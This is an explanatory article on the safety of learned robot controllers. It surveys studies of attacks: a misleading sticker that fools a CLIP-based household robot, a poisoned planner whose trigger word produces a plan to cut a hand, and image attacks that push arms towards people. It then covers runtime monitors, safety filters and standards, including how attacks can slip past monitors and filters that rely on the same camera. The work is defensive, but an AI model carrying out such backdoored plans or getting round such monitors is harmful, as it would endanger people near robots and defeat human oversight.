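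The defect was harmful because it was moderate in size. Propellers with larger defects broke within seconds of normal use, so their owner would probably have discovered the problem on the ground, and smaller defects made no meaningful difference. A few minutes at full speed on a test bench would probably have exposed the altered propeller, because only unaltered ones survived that test.

### Why a hidden defect can cost more than a stop

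Factory staff know when and where a problem occurred if the robot stops or drops a part in plain view, but the number of suspect parts keeps growing if it damages a part and carries on.

Suppose an arm handles one part every 19 seconds, or about 1,500 in an eight-hour shift. A ten-minute stop means making about 32 fewer parts. If the arm instead cracks one part in a hundred and nobody notices until the end of the shift, only about 15 parts are defective, but nobody knows which ones, so the factory may have to test or scrap all 1,500.

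A defect also costs more the later it is found. If a cracked board is found on the workbench, the maker loses one board. If it is found inside a machine, someone has to take the machine apart, and after a sale the maker may have to recall the whole batch. The drone's owner lost far more than the price of a propeller, and someone underneath could have been hurt.

Hidden defects sometimes cost a factory less than stops do. A scratch that no customer sees may cost nothing, while a stop can be very expensive if a whole production line has to wait. Which costs more depends on how well the factory tests its parts and on what happens when a part fails.

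The propeller is only an analogy for learned robots. Experiments on learned policies normally stop when the run ends, so they do not measure how often a robot's work looks right but fails later. Such failures are still realistic. The small deviation that Quarta and colleagues measured could spoil a part without stopping the arm. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot inserting a battery the wrong way round, which also requires no unusual force or speed.

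### A household robot that fetches the wrong object

In a home, a robot can move accurately and still do harm by bringing the wrong object. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested whether printed stickers could cause this mistake in a simulated robot that has to find a requested object, pick it up and take it to a given place. The robot uses several programs instead of a single policy.

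One program finds the outline and position of each object. Another, CLIP, scores how well the image of each object matches the words of the request. The robot stores the results in a three-dimensional map, which it uses to decide where to go and what to grasp.

The attack targeted the object-recognition layer. CLIP can classify an image by the text in it rather than by the object it shows, so it can mistake a sticker with the requested object's name for the object itself. The attacker needs brief access to the home but not to the robot's software.

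The original robot did not use CLIP to identify objects, so it would have been immune to the stickers. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to represent other designs that use it, after confirming that stickers could mislead an existing CLIP-based navigation robot. The results therefore apply to robots that identify objects with CLIP, not to household robots in general.

Even before the attack, the robot completed just 10 of 1,199 tasks and failed only at the final placement in another 49. Iranmanesh and Liu limited the test to these 59 tasks because they could not have blamed the sticker for failures in the rest. With a sticker in the scene, the robot picked up the wrong item in 40 of the 59 runs, or 68%.

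Requested objects normally scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. The threshold was 0.28, so an error of a few hundredths could redirect the whole task by sending the robot to a different part of the room.

The mistake persisted because no later step checked the map. In several runs, the robot classified the sticker early, explored elsewhere for several seconds and returned to pick it up. In seven runs, it carried the wrong item to the destination and placed it there. In the other 33, it carried the item there but failed to place it, just as it had failed to place the correct object before the attack.

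In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself. The simulator lets the robot pick up anything close enough, without modelling contact, so a real gripper might have failed to lift a flat sticker. In the other three, the robot picked up a knife that was in front of the sticker.

A robot that grasps the wrong object wastes time if it delivers a sticker, but could injure someone if it hands them a knife. Iranmanesh and Liu call the effect of a wrong grasp irreversible within the run, but a person, or a robot with a corrected map, could put the object back.

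They suggest three remedies but did not test them: confirming each label from several angles, treating images that contain text as suspect, and classifying the object again just before the grasp. The last may not help much against this attack. The sticker was still in view when the robot picked up the object, so classifying it again might well have produced the same wrong label.

### A poisoned planner and a model hand

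In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University in New York attacked a different layer, the language model that turns a request into a list of steps. They poisoned a small set of parameters that adapts a general language model to a robot's tasks, so that a trigger word in a later request makes the adapted model produce a harmful plan. The attacker must supply the training data or control this tuning, but needs no access to the robot or the general model.

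When the trigger was present, plans from seven language models included between 97% and 100% of the intended harmful steps. The measure counts finding a knife, picking it up and cutting a hand equally, so a plan without the cut would still score two-thirds. But with rates this high, nearly all the plans must have included the cut. The models almost never included the harmful steps in response to ordinary requests.

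The physical demonstration used a UR5e arm on a wheeled base, in front of a table with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. When asked to serve an apple, the robot planned to put the apple on a cutting board, pick up the knife and cut the hand. The paper reports no success rate for this demonstration, and its near-perfect figures apply only to written plans.

No fingers were at risk, despite the title of *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026). DeGeurin reports that the team has also designed a defence that uses a language model to catch a harmful plan before the robot carries it out.

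In this attack, the planner gives a normal cutting skill the wrong target, so no error in the arm's motion is needed. A simple rule in the cutting program that permits only food as a target would block this plan even if the planner remained poisoned, provided the robot could reliably tell food from a hand.

### Distance, speed and forbidden contact

*ANNIE* measures danger to people more directly than most attack studies, because it counts an attack as successful only if the robot breaks a safety rule. The attack is on the policy's camera images. The rules draw on ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work alongside people, and define three classes of violation:

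- A critical violation occurs when a robot holding a dangerous tool gets too close to a person.
- A dangerous violation occurs near a person when the gripper or an object moves too fast, or when the robot lets go at the wrong time.
- A risky violation occurs when the robot hits something it should not touch, with nobody in the immediate area.

The condition for avoiding a critical violation, for example, is

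‖x_gripper − x_person‖ > T

where the left side is the distance between the gripper and the person, and T is the smallest distance allowed. ISO/TS 15066 also deals with the force of contact, but none of these rules measures it. A violation is therefore a hazardous situation, which may or may not lead to an injury.

The researchers built nine simulated scenarios, three for each class, and attacked two policies, ACT and Baku. They had full access to the policies and altered every camera frame. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot broke the rule, with 20 test runs per scenario.

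| Class | Scenario | Baku | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Cut an apple with a knife | 70% | 50% |
| Critical | Open canned food | 80% | 30% |
| Critical | Open a box with scissors | 100% | 100% |
| Dangerous | Place a cup on a plate | 10% | 20% |
| Dangerous | Put a fork near a plate | 100% | 50% |
| Dangerous | Put an apple on a plate | 70% | 60% |
| Risky | Put a sponge in a sink | 80% | 100% |
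| Risky | Pour wine into a cup | 30% | 10% |
| Risky | Take coffee | 50% | 30% |

These results average 72% for critical violations, 52% for dangerous ones and 50% for risky ones. The paper's introduction instead gives 52%, 67% and 50%, without explaining the difference. The results also vary widely within each class, so the scenario and the policy matter at least as much as the class.

The results confirm that task failure is a poor measure of danger. When ACT had to place a cup on a plate, the attack reduced its success rate to zero but caused a safety violation in only 20% of runs. When Baku had to open a box with scissors, every run under attack broke the safety rule, yet the policy kept about 40% of its normal success rate. Counting only completed tasks would make the cup scenario look worse than the scissors scenario.

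Comparing versions of the attack suggests that aiming it matters. The robots broke the rules in 10% of runs when the attack pushed the arm in random directions, in 30% when it pushed in one fixed direction towards the person, and in 50% under the full attack, which adjusted the direction as the scene changed. The paper does not report how often the robots broke the rules without an attack.

When the attacker had no access to the policy and prepared the images with a substitute model instead, the attack's success rate against ACT fell from 50% to 10%.

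The researchers also tested whether the attacker had to alter every frame. In one scenario with Baku, altering every frame caused a violation in every run, and so did altering only selected frames, about one in three on average. Altering every second or third frame on a fixed schedule caused violations less often. The selected frames were concentrated early in the movement, which fits the evidence that errors take time to build up before contact. A single scenario does not establish that altering a third of the frames would usually be enough.

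In one test, a real UR3 arm holding a knife was instructed to cut an apple. In four of ten trials, the arm turned the knife towards a nearby person and moved closer. The researchers had applied the attack to recorded images and actions, then replayed the resulting movements on the arm. The test shows that a real arm can make these dangerous movements, but not that the attack would work while the policy responds to live images.

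### Recorded injuries and their causes

News reports and accident records up to December 2026 have yielded no injury or loss traced to an adversarial input, such as an altered image, a misleading sticker or a poisoned demonstration. Some cases may have gone unrecognized, because a poisoned policy that drops parts can look like a badly trained one, and a factory may have no reason to examine the training data.

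Robots have injured people by accident. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell in March 2018 to adjust a sensor. The worker asked the operator to restart the equipment, watched three robots complete two cycles, and entered one robot's area during the third cycle. Its arm came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a probe, which pierced the skull.

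*Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, in The Machine Record, describes another case, from February 2019. A worker went inside a machine to find a fault in a laser and closed the safety door. The arm then struck the worker, rupturing their intestine. In the fatal accident, the arm appears to have been following its usual cycle. A robot can therefore kill without any motion error if a person is in its path.

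Some recent cases have no established cause, so they are not evidence of attacks on a policy, though they may be evidence that robots are dangerous. *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* (Herda, 2026) reports that a robot, apparently a Unitree G1 humanoid, kicked a small child in the stomach in front of other children and adults. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that a delivery robot repeatedly struck and injured a woman.

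Ordinary hacking is a separate problem because it exploits software flaws rather than errors in what a policy has learned. Besides the Unitree takeovers, Modern Robotics describes flaws that let strangers control other people's robot vacuum cleaners or take over a robot dog. These are vulnerabilities rather than recorded cases of harm, and according to the article, the practical risk to most British households is small at present.

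Researchers have also changed the behaviour of real robots in public demonstrations. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026) describes one by VicOne, a robot security company, at a conference in Taiwan. A robot dog had learned to respond to a picture of a smiling woman with a heart gesture and to a picture of a boxer with a fighting pose. When a researcher put a flyer with words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its fists and punched. The flyer made the robot switch from one learned behaviour to another, as the misspelled instructions did when they sent a bowl to the wrong place.

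## Detecting and overriding a dangerous motion in time

A robot can avoid irreversible damage only while some action can still change the outcome. A program has to detect the dangerous motion, choose a response and stop the arm before then:

t_detect + t_decide + t_stop < t_left

Here t_left is the time until no action can prevent the failure.

Suppose an arm moves at 0.25 metres per second towards a vase 20 cm away and can brake at 2 m/s². The arm runs actions in chunks of eight at 20 commands per second, so in the worst case the program waits 0.4 seconds for the next image. It then needs 0.04 seconds to detect the problem and 0.05 seconds to choose a response. The arm travels about 12 cm in that time and 1.6 cm more while braking, so it stops about 6 cm short of the vase. At 0.5 metres per second, it would hit the vase before it began to brake.

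A falling glass leaves even less time. From a height h, it lands after

t = √(2h/g)

which is 0.43 seconds for 0.9 m, roughly the height of a kitchen worktop. If the gripper opens at the start of a chunk, the policy gets its next image 0.4 seconds later, when the glass is about 11 cm above the floor and falling at nearly 4 metres per second. No ordinary arm could catch it in the remaining 0.03 seconds, so the real deadline is the moment before the fingers open.

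A program can meet that deadline by checking commands before the arm carries them out, because the policy predicts the whole chunk of actions before the first one starts. If the command to open the gripper is eighth in the chunk, the program has 0.35 seconds to block it.

### What runtime monitors measure

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running policy and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. It calculates a score from the run so far and compares it with a threshold. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the detection time as the first moment when the score exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold gives earlier alarms but also more false ones.

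*SAFE* (2025) found that a VLA model's internal signals looked similar when the policy was failing, even on different tasks. It trained a small network to recognise this pattern from successful and failed runs, then tested it on new tasks. Over four simulated combinations of model and benchmark, the best version had an average ROC-AUC of 78%, compared with 74% for the best alternative. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50%.

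*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs because recording failures can be slow and expensive. In its most reliable version, a network learns to turn observations from those runs into numbers that resemble random noise centred on zero. An unfamiliar observation usually ends up further from zero, and the squared distance is used as the failure score.

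FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real arms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag. Both figures use whichever score worked best in each case, so choosing a score in advance would probably give worse results.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, which combines two detectors. One, STAC, compares successive action chunks. The chunks overlap in time, so a policy with a steady plan should predict similar movements for the overlap. STAC samples many possible chunks, measures how much those predictions have changed and adds up the changes over the run.

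STAC would not detect a robot that steadily puts an object in the wrong place, so the other detector, a vision-language model, uses the video to check whether the task is progressing. In a test with a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs.

| Monitor | What it measures | Computing time per check |
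|---|---|---|
| SAFE | The policy's internal signals | Under 1 ms |
| FAIL-Detect | How unfamiliar the camera images and joint readings are | 33 to 40 ms |
| STAC | How much the plan changes between chunks | 1.45 s with 256 samples |
| Sentinel's vision-language model | Progress in the video | 14 s on average in 2024 |

Agia and colleagues call STAC's computing overhead negligible, but Xu and colleagues measured it at 1.45 seconds, more than three times as long as the glass takes to fall. Even the fast monitors, SAFE and FAIL-Detect, may be delayed because they update their scores only when the policy predicts a new chunk.

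### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

All three systems use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past examples, to limit false alarms. In its simplest form, an engineer records N successful runs, notes the highest score in each and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. To limit false alarms to a share α of successful runs, the engineer sets the threshold at the score in position

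k = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. With 50 runs and a limit of 5%, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 2 in 51, or 3.9%.

With ten runs, k would be 11, but there are only ten scores, so the false-alarm limit can't be set below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Agia and colleagues had only ten successful runs to calibrate STAC on the real robot, so the false-alarm rate they observed on it is weak evidence of a 5% limit.

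SAFE and FAIL-Detect use a threshold that changes during the task. At each step, it equals the average score of the successful runs plus a margin. A score that is normal while the gripper closes can therefore raise an alarm during free movement.

### Why the guarantee may fail under attack

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new run is no more likely than any of the calibration runs to have a high score. An attack breaks this assumption by changing the images, the instruction or the motion.

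A detector may raise too many alarms in unfamiliar conditions. In tests on real arms, Xu and colleagues gave the robot a towel of a new colour, or crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, some versions of FAIL-Detect classified nearly every run as a failure, including successful ones. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but nobody can record such runs for an attack they haven't foreseen.

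Missing a failure is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. The guarantee covers only successful runs, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. An attacked robot can therefore fail undetected, without the guarantee being broken, if its scores stay in the normal range. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a monitor that compared a policy's stated plan with its actions mostly missed deliberately altered images, with a ROC-AUC between 55% and 69%.

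A guarantee that also covers failures requires examples of failures. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) annotated 3,180 runs and set a threshold that limits both false alarms and the share of failures without a timely alarm. Under familiar conditions, both limits held in every experiment where the method could certify a threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those experiments, compared with 0% to 21% for other monitors. These figures are no reason to expect the limits to hold under an attack designed to cause failure, which is probably a bigger change than a new task.

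### How early the alarms come

Many alarms come only after the failure has happened. SAFE raised alarms on a real robot after the policy had frozen or an object had slipped out of the gripper. FAIL-Detect raised one when two simulated arms dropped a hammer. Agia and colleagues say that Sentinel aims to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. Such alarms help if the robot can pick the object up again, but not if the object has already broken, as a dropped glass would.

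Podolinsky and colleagues suggest that the training data is partly responsible. A monitor that learns from entire failed runs also learns what the scene looks like after the mistake. A person marked the moment of failure, when the robot made an obvious mistake or needed help, and the researchers trained their monitor only on the part of the run before it. On new tasks, this monitor improved a measure of early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative.

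Reliable early warnings are also hard to produce because the steps just before a failure are rare. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a monitor for partly covered camera views had a ROC-AUC of 97%. But its average precision, roughly the share of warnings that were correct across thresholds, was only about 35%, and it often gave warnings during clean runs.

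Unfamiliar images are also an imperfect sign of failure. *VLA-Scope* (2026) detected them with a ROC-AUC of about 95%, but policies sometimes succeed despite them. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) points out that a policy can also fail when nothing looks unusual.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Even an early alarm can do more harm than good if the response is costly. Suppose a share p of runs fail, a correct alarm saves an amount S, and a false alarm costs C. If the monitor catches every failure, acting on its alarms is worthwhile only when the false-alarm rate on successful runs is below

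f = p / (1 − p) × S / C

If 10% of runs fail and a correct alarm saves a quarter of what a false alarm costs, the limit on false alarms is 2.8%. If a correct alarm also saves a glass worth twice the cost of a false alarm, the limit rises to 25%.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed calculation for simulated robots that stop and start again after an alarm. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worse than never intervening if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. None of the real monitors they tested was clearly better than never intervening. They accounted for time and resets but not breakage, so we can conclude little from their results about robots that handle glass or work near people.

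They also restarted runs from saved states to find out when recovery was still possible. In one failed run, the state at step 48 met their standard for recoverability, but the state at step 56, one action chunk later, did not. An alarm can therefore be too late if it is raised only after the next image.

### Safety filters and the point of no return

A safety filter replaces a policy's action when that action would lead to an unsafe state. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, finds those states by calculating which states a system can still reach or avoid.

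An engineer first defines the failure set, which contains every state in which the failure has already happened, such as the arm touching the vase. The unsafe set is larger because it also includes the states from which failure is unavoidable. An arm moving toward the vase from 5 cm away is in the unsafe set if it needs 6 cm to stop.

The boundary of the unsafe set comes from a value function V. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write it as

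V(s) = min { ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

In this equation, ℓ(s) is the safety margin in state s, which is negative inside the failure set, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V is the smallest margin that will occur if the robot acts as safely as possible from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable.

For the arm and the vase, ℓ is the distance d between them. With speed v and maximum braking b,

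V = d − v² / (2b)

An arm moving at 0.5 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² needs 6.25 cm to stop. V, the distance to the vase minus this stopping distance, is 3.75 cm when the vase is 10 cm away. When the vase is 5 cm away, V is −1.25 cm, and the arm can't stop before hitting it.

The filter predicts the state that the policy's next action would produce. If V in that state is above a small margin ε, the arm carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action that keeps V as high as possible. The margin is necessary because an arm exactly on the boundary has no room for delay or error. A filter that checked only once per 0.4-second chunk would need an extra 20 cm of room at this speed, so checking every command is much better.

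### The disturbance as an opponent

So far, the calculation assumes that the arm moves as commanded. A more cautious version treats the disturbance as an opponent that always pushes in the worst way. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, gives the value function as

V(x, t) = inf_d sup_u min_τ ℓ(ξ(τ; x, u, d))

where x is the starting state, u the robot's commands, d the disturbance, ξ the resulting path and τ any moment up to time t. The robot tries to keep the smallest margin on the path large, while the opponent tries to make it small. A state is unsafe if the opponent can cause a failure whatever the robot does.

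Suppose the opponent can push the arm towards the vase and cancel part of its braking. The table gives the distance at which a collision becomes unavoidable, assuming normal braking of 2 m/s².

| Speed of the arm | No push | Push cancels 0.5 m/s² | Push cancels 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 1.6 cm | 2.1 cm | 3.1 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 6.3 cm | 8.3 cm | 12.5 cm |
| 1 m/s | 25 cm | 33 cm | 50 cm |

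A push that cancels half the braking doubles the unsafe distance. If it cancels all the braking, an arm moving towards the vase is unsafe at any distance. Engineers therefore have to decide how strong a disturbance to allow for. The filter may act too late if they underestimate the disturbance, but overestimating it may restrict the robot so much that it can hardly work.

An adversarial patch that misleads only the policy does not enlarge this set, because the filter can override any command from the policy, whatever caused it. A jammed joint or tampered controller can enlarge the set because it weakens the arm's ability to carry out the filter's own commands.

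### Learning the unsafe set from images

A formula for how close sweets are to spilling from a bag is much harder to write than one for the distance to a vase. Nakamura and colleagues instead trained a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after each action, using a compressed, or latent, description of the camera images. They trained a second network to recognise failures from labelled images, then estimated V by trying out actions inside the world model. They call the result a latent safety filter.

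In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against all contact would have been too strict. The researchers compared their filter with a method that blocks actions when the estimated risk exceeds a chosen limit. The table gives the results of 50 runs for each method.

| Method | Lifted the green block safely | Toppled a red block | Neither |
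|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced the number of runs with a toppled block from 18 to 10 without making the robot too cautious to finish. In one recorded run, the value function classified the state as unsafe from step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had visibly fallen by step 28. By definition, it was already too late to save them by step 14, so the filter has to step in earlier, which is why the researchers used a positive ε.

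They also tested a filter on a real Franka arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. To get a policy that spilled often, they trained it on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed. The policy spilled in 73.4% of 15 runs without the filter and in 26.4% with it. The robot often emptied about 85% of the bag without the filter, but with it, three of the four spills were a single Skittle and the largest was 24% of the bag.

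The same filter did not hinder a better policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it. It also worked when a person steered the arm, blocking a sharp upward pull on the closed end but allowing a lift from the open end.

### Limits set during use, and slipping objects

A filter trained to prevent spills gives no protection against other failures. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define the failure with a picture. A network measures how closely the current scene resembles the picture, and the filter keeps the scene from becoming too similar to it. The user can forbid a different area of a table by supplying a new picture, without retraining the filter.

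The researchers tested AnySafe on a Franka arm that swept small objects with a brush. They replayed 30 recorded sweeps that pushed the objects towards a forbidden area, and the objects were inside it less than 2% of the time. They also chose an area between two of the areas for which they had trained separate filters. AnySafe recognised it as unsafe, but none of the separate filters did.

AnySafe uses conformal prediction to limit missed failures instead of false alarms. If the user allows fewer misses, the margin around the forbidden area widens. However, the guarantee covers only the measure of similarity, and the value function may still be wrong. The method also assumes that new images resemble those in the training data.

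Slipping is harder to judge from pictures because it depends on weight and friction. In *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025) used a physics simulator to check a planned movement before the robot carried it out. They divided the friction each contact needed by the friction available, so a value of 1 meant the object was about to slip. They made a similar calculation for the load on the motors.

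In a simulated test, two arms passed a box between them whose exact mass and friction were unknown. The program simulated the planned movement once with the most likely values, picked out the two riskiest moments and tested each with 2,304 combinations of mass and friction. The average score was 0.733 for slipping and 0.781 for the motors. The limit was 0.75, so the filter rejected the plan.

The researchers then assumed that the robot had first tested the box, which narrowed the range of possible masses and raised the estimate of friction. With these estimates, the scores fell to 0.319 and 0.367, and the filter accepted the plan.

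But an average can hide a serious risk. If the score is 0.6 for nine in ten combinations of the unknown values and 1 for the rest, the average is only 0.64, although the robot might drop the box one time in ten. Assuming the worst combination would catch this case but would reject more plans. The study tested only how to recognise danger, because it had no safe action to substitute for a rejected plan.

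### Control barrier functions and simple limits

A control barrier function is another way to build a safety filter. An engineer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and requires that

dh/dt ≥ −γh

so h may shrink only slowly as it approaches zero. If h is the distance to the vase and γ is 2 per second, the arm may approach at 50 cm per second from 25 cm away, but at only 20 cm per second from 10 cm. The filter then chooses the permitted command closest to the policy's.

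The reachability filter would let the arm move at full speed until it was just over 6 cm plus the margin away, then brake hard. The barrier function would slow the arm earlier and more gently, which is better for a full cup. According to Li, barrier functions are fast enough to run in real time, but a valid one is difficult to design for a complex robot. The arm must always be able to slow down as the function requires, and engineers rarely have a simple formula for spilling or toppling.

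Fixed limits on speed and force are simpler still. Reducing the top speed from 0.5 to 0.25 metres per second cuts both the stopping distance and the energy of a collision to a quarter. A force limit can stop an arm from pressing harder on a stuck peg. Neither limit needs a camera, so an altered image can't affect them.

However, such limits would not have stopped the backdoored factory arms from dropping screws, and a force limit reacts only after contact, which may be too late for thin glass. Simple limits are a good first layer of protection, but they can't replace a filter that accounts for what the robot is holding.

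### A filter that depends on the same camera

An altered image can mislead a filter as well as a policy. The latent safety filters estimate the state of the scene from camera images, so a patch might make a tipping block look stable. SAFE is also vulnerable, because it computes its score from the internals of the policy under attack. None of the latent-filter experiments tested an adversarial patch, so it is unclear how well the filters would work against one.

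Independent sensors are the most direct remedy. Joint sensors measure where the arm is, force sensors detect contact, and lidar measures distance with laser light. Li trained filters for a Unitree G1 humanoid with a camera, with lidar and with both. The robot had the fewest collisions and stayed furthest from obstacles when the filter used both. These tests involved ordinary obstacles, not attacks. Because a single network combined the two sensors, a misleading image could still affect the result, whereas two separate filters could each stop the robot.

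Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of failures. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4% of failures, but if they share a camera, they may both miss the same 20%. Extra monitors also add false alarms, a drawback that Agia and colleagues acknowledge for Sentinel. Two monitors that each have a 5% false-alarm rate can together reach 10%.

Separate sensors don't help if an intruder controls the computer that reads them. An intruder with the kind of access researchers gained to the ABB and Unitree robots might be able to switch off a filter running on that computer. A stop circuit with its own sensor and a direct connection to the motors' power would be harder to disable.

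### Approximate guarantees

Reachability analysis guarantees safety only if the value function and the model of the robot are correct. A latent safety filter can be wrong about how the scene will change, what counts as a failure, or which states are unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues say that because of these possible errors, their filter has no formal assurance of safety.

The researchers also replayed a movement known to cause spills. The filter prevented spills with Skittles bags of new colours and on a black tablecloth, but failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which were stiffer. It failed with the classic bag even though it began to override the movement before the spill. The researchers suspect that the filter recognised the bag as similar but predicted its motion wrongly.

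Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. In a simulated driving test, a filter built on a world model trained without any right turns classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a collision. For an attacked robot, wrongly classifying a dangerous state as safe is the worse mistake, since the disturbance may push the arm into positions that the training data never covered.

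A larger ε gives some protection against small errors. Li describes later work that also uses the world model's uncertainty, so the filter can detect unfamiliar and possibly unsafe scenes. This should help with strange bags and images, but the filter would intervene more often, and its response would have to be safe in unfamiliar situations.

### When stopping causes the damage

Stopping seems the obvious response to an alarm, but a sudden stop can spill or drop what the robot is carrying. When a cup slows down at a rate a, the surface of the liquid tilts, and in a cup 8 cm wide it rises at the front edge by about

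4 cm × a / g

The tea rises 0.8 cm when the robot decelerates at 2 m/s² and 2 cm at 5 m/s², not counting any sloshing. If the tea is 1 cm below the rim, the harder stop spills it. But from 0.5 m/s, the gentler stop takes 6.25 cm instead of 2.5 cm, which may be too far to avoid a collision.

Braking a downward motion also increases the grip force needed to hold an object. The 0.5 kg object from the earlier friction example needs 6.1 N from each finger when it is still. If the arm is lowering it and brakes at 5 m/s², each finger needs 9.3 N. A gripper that presses with 8 N per finger would hold the object at rest but drop it during the stop. Braking may also strain the motors. In the test by Johansson and colleagues, the motors were most at risk when an arm stopped the box's downward movement after the handover.

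Staying still can be harmful too. A robot that freezes while pouring leaves the kettle tilted, and one that freezes while trapping someone's hand against a table keeps pressing on the hand. Cutting the power may be no better, since some grippers lose their hold without it.

A fixed recovery routine has similar problems. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested one in which the arm paused, lowered and released any object it seemed to be holding, and moved away before the policy resumed. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a state from which the robot could recover if the policy continued without the routine. That number rose to 34 if the robot could also use the routine. In other tests, the routine made recovery less likely.

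The right response depends on what the robot is doing. An empty gripper can usually stop at once, while an arm carrying a cup should keep its grip and slow down gently. A robot that is pouring should first turn the kettle upright, and one that has trapped a person's hand should move away. Engineers can prepare these responses in advance, so the robot only has to choose between them when time is short.

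That choice requires knowing what is happening. The monitor by Podolinsky and colleagues predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a bad placement, and adds less than a millisecond per step. But it relies on the policy's internal signals, so an attack could corrupt its predictions. The distance between the gripper's fingers and the force on them can show, without a camera, whether it is holding something, but they can't distinguish a glass from a tin of the same width.

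## Safety assurance for learned controllers in factories and homes

A company that sells or installs a robot has to show in advance that its protections are good enough. Engineers do this with a risk assessment, in which they list the hazards, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to first design hazards out, then add protective measures, and finally warn users about the remaining risks.

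### Keeping the task program out of the safety argument

Much of the protection comes from safety functions, parts of a machine's control system designed to reduce a risk. For example, a light curtain stops the arm when someone reaches into the robot's cell. Engineers keep each safety function simple and verify it separately from the task program. They then don't have to show that the task program itself is safe, because the safety functions override it.

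Speed and separation monitoring works this way. A scanner measures how close people are, and the robot stops before anyone can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, the specification on which *ANNIE* based its safety rules, gives a formula for the smallest permitted distance. In simplified form it is

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + v_r² / (2b) + C

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the system's reaction time, T_s the time the arm needs to stop, b its braking and C a margin for measurement error and reach. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking of 2 m/s² and a margin of 10 cm, S is about 77 cm.

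This formula doesn't include the policy. An altered image may make the policy swing the arm towards a technician, but the arm still stops in time if the scanner and brakes work.

The scanner and brakes must therefore be very reliable. Many robot safety functions have to meet performance level d of ISO 13849, a standard for safety-related controls. This level allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can show that a scanner or relay meets this limit by using the known failure rates of its components and accounting for duplicate circuits and automatic self-tests. They have no comparable data for a neural network with billions of parameters.

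### What speed, force and separation limits miss

These limits cover the ways a moving arm can hit or crush someone, but not harm that depends on what the arm is holding or what it leaves behind. The backdoored factory arms dropped screws without exceeding any limit, and an arm can fit a battery the wrong way round at a safe speed. An arm that holds a knife firmly and moves slowly can still leave the blade where someone will reach for a plate.

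A good risk assessment of a traditional cell includes such hazards, because the engineer knows what the arm will hold at each moment and where it will put it. With a learned policy, the arm may pick up anything within reach and carry it anywhere, so the engineer has to consider every combination of object and place. In a factory, a fence solves most of this problem by keeping people away, but it doesn't protect the product, and most homes have no room for a fence.

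### The current factory standards

ISO's *Robotics* (2025) is Part 1 of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the arm alone, as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished application and the cell around it and, according to The Robot Report, emphasizes risk assessment.

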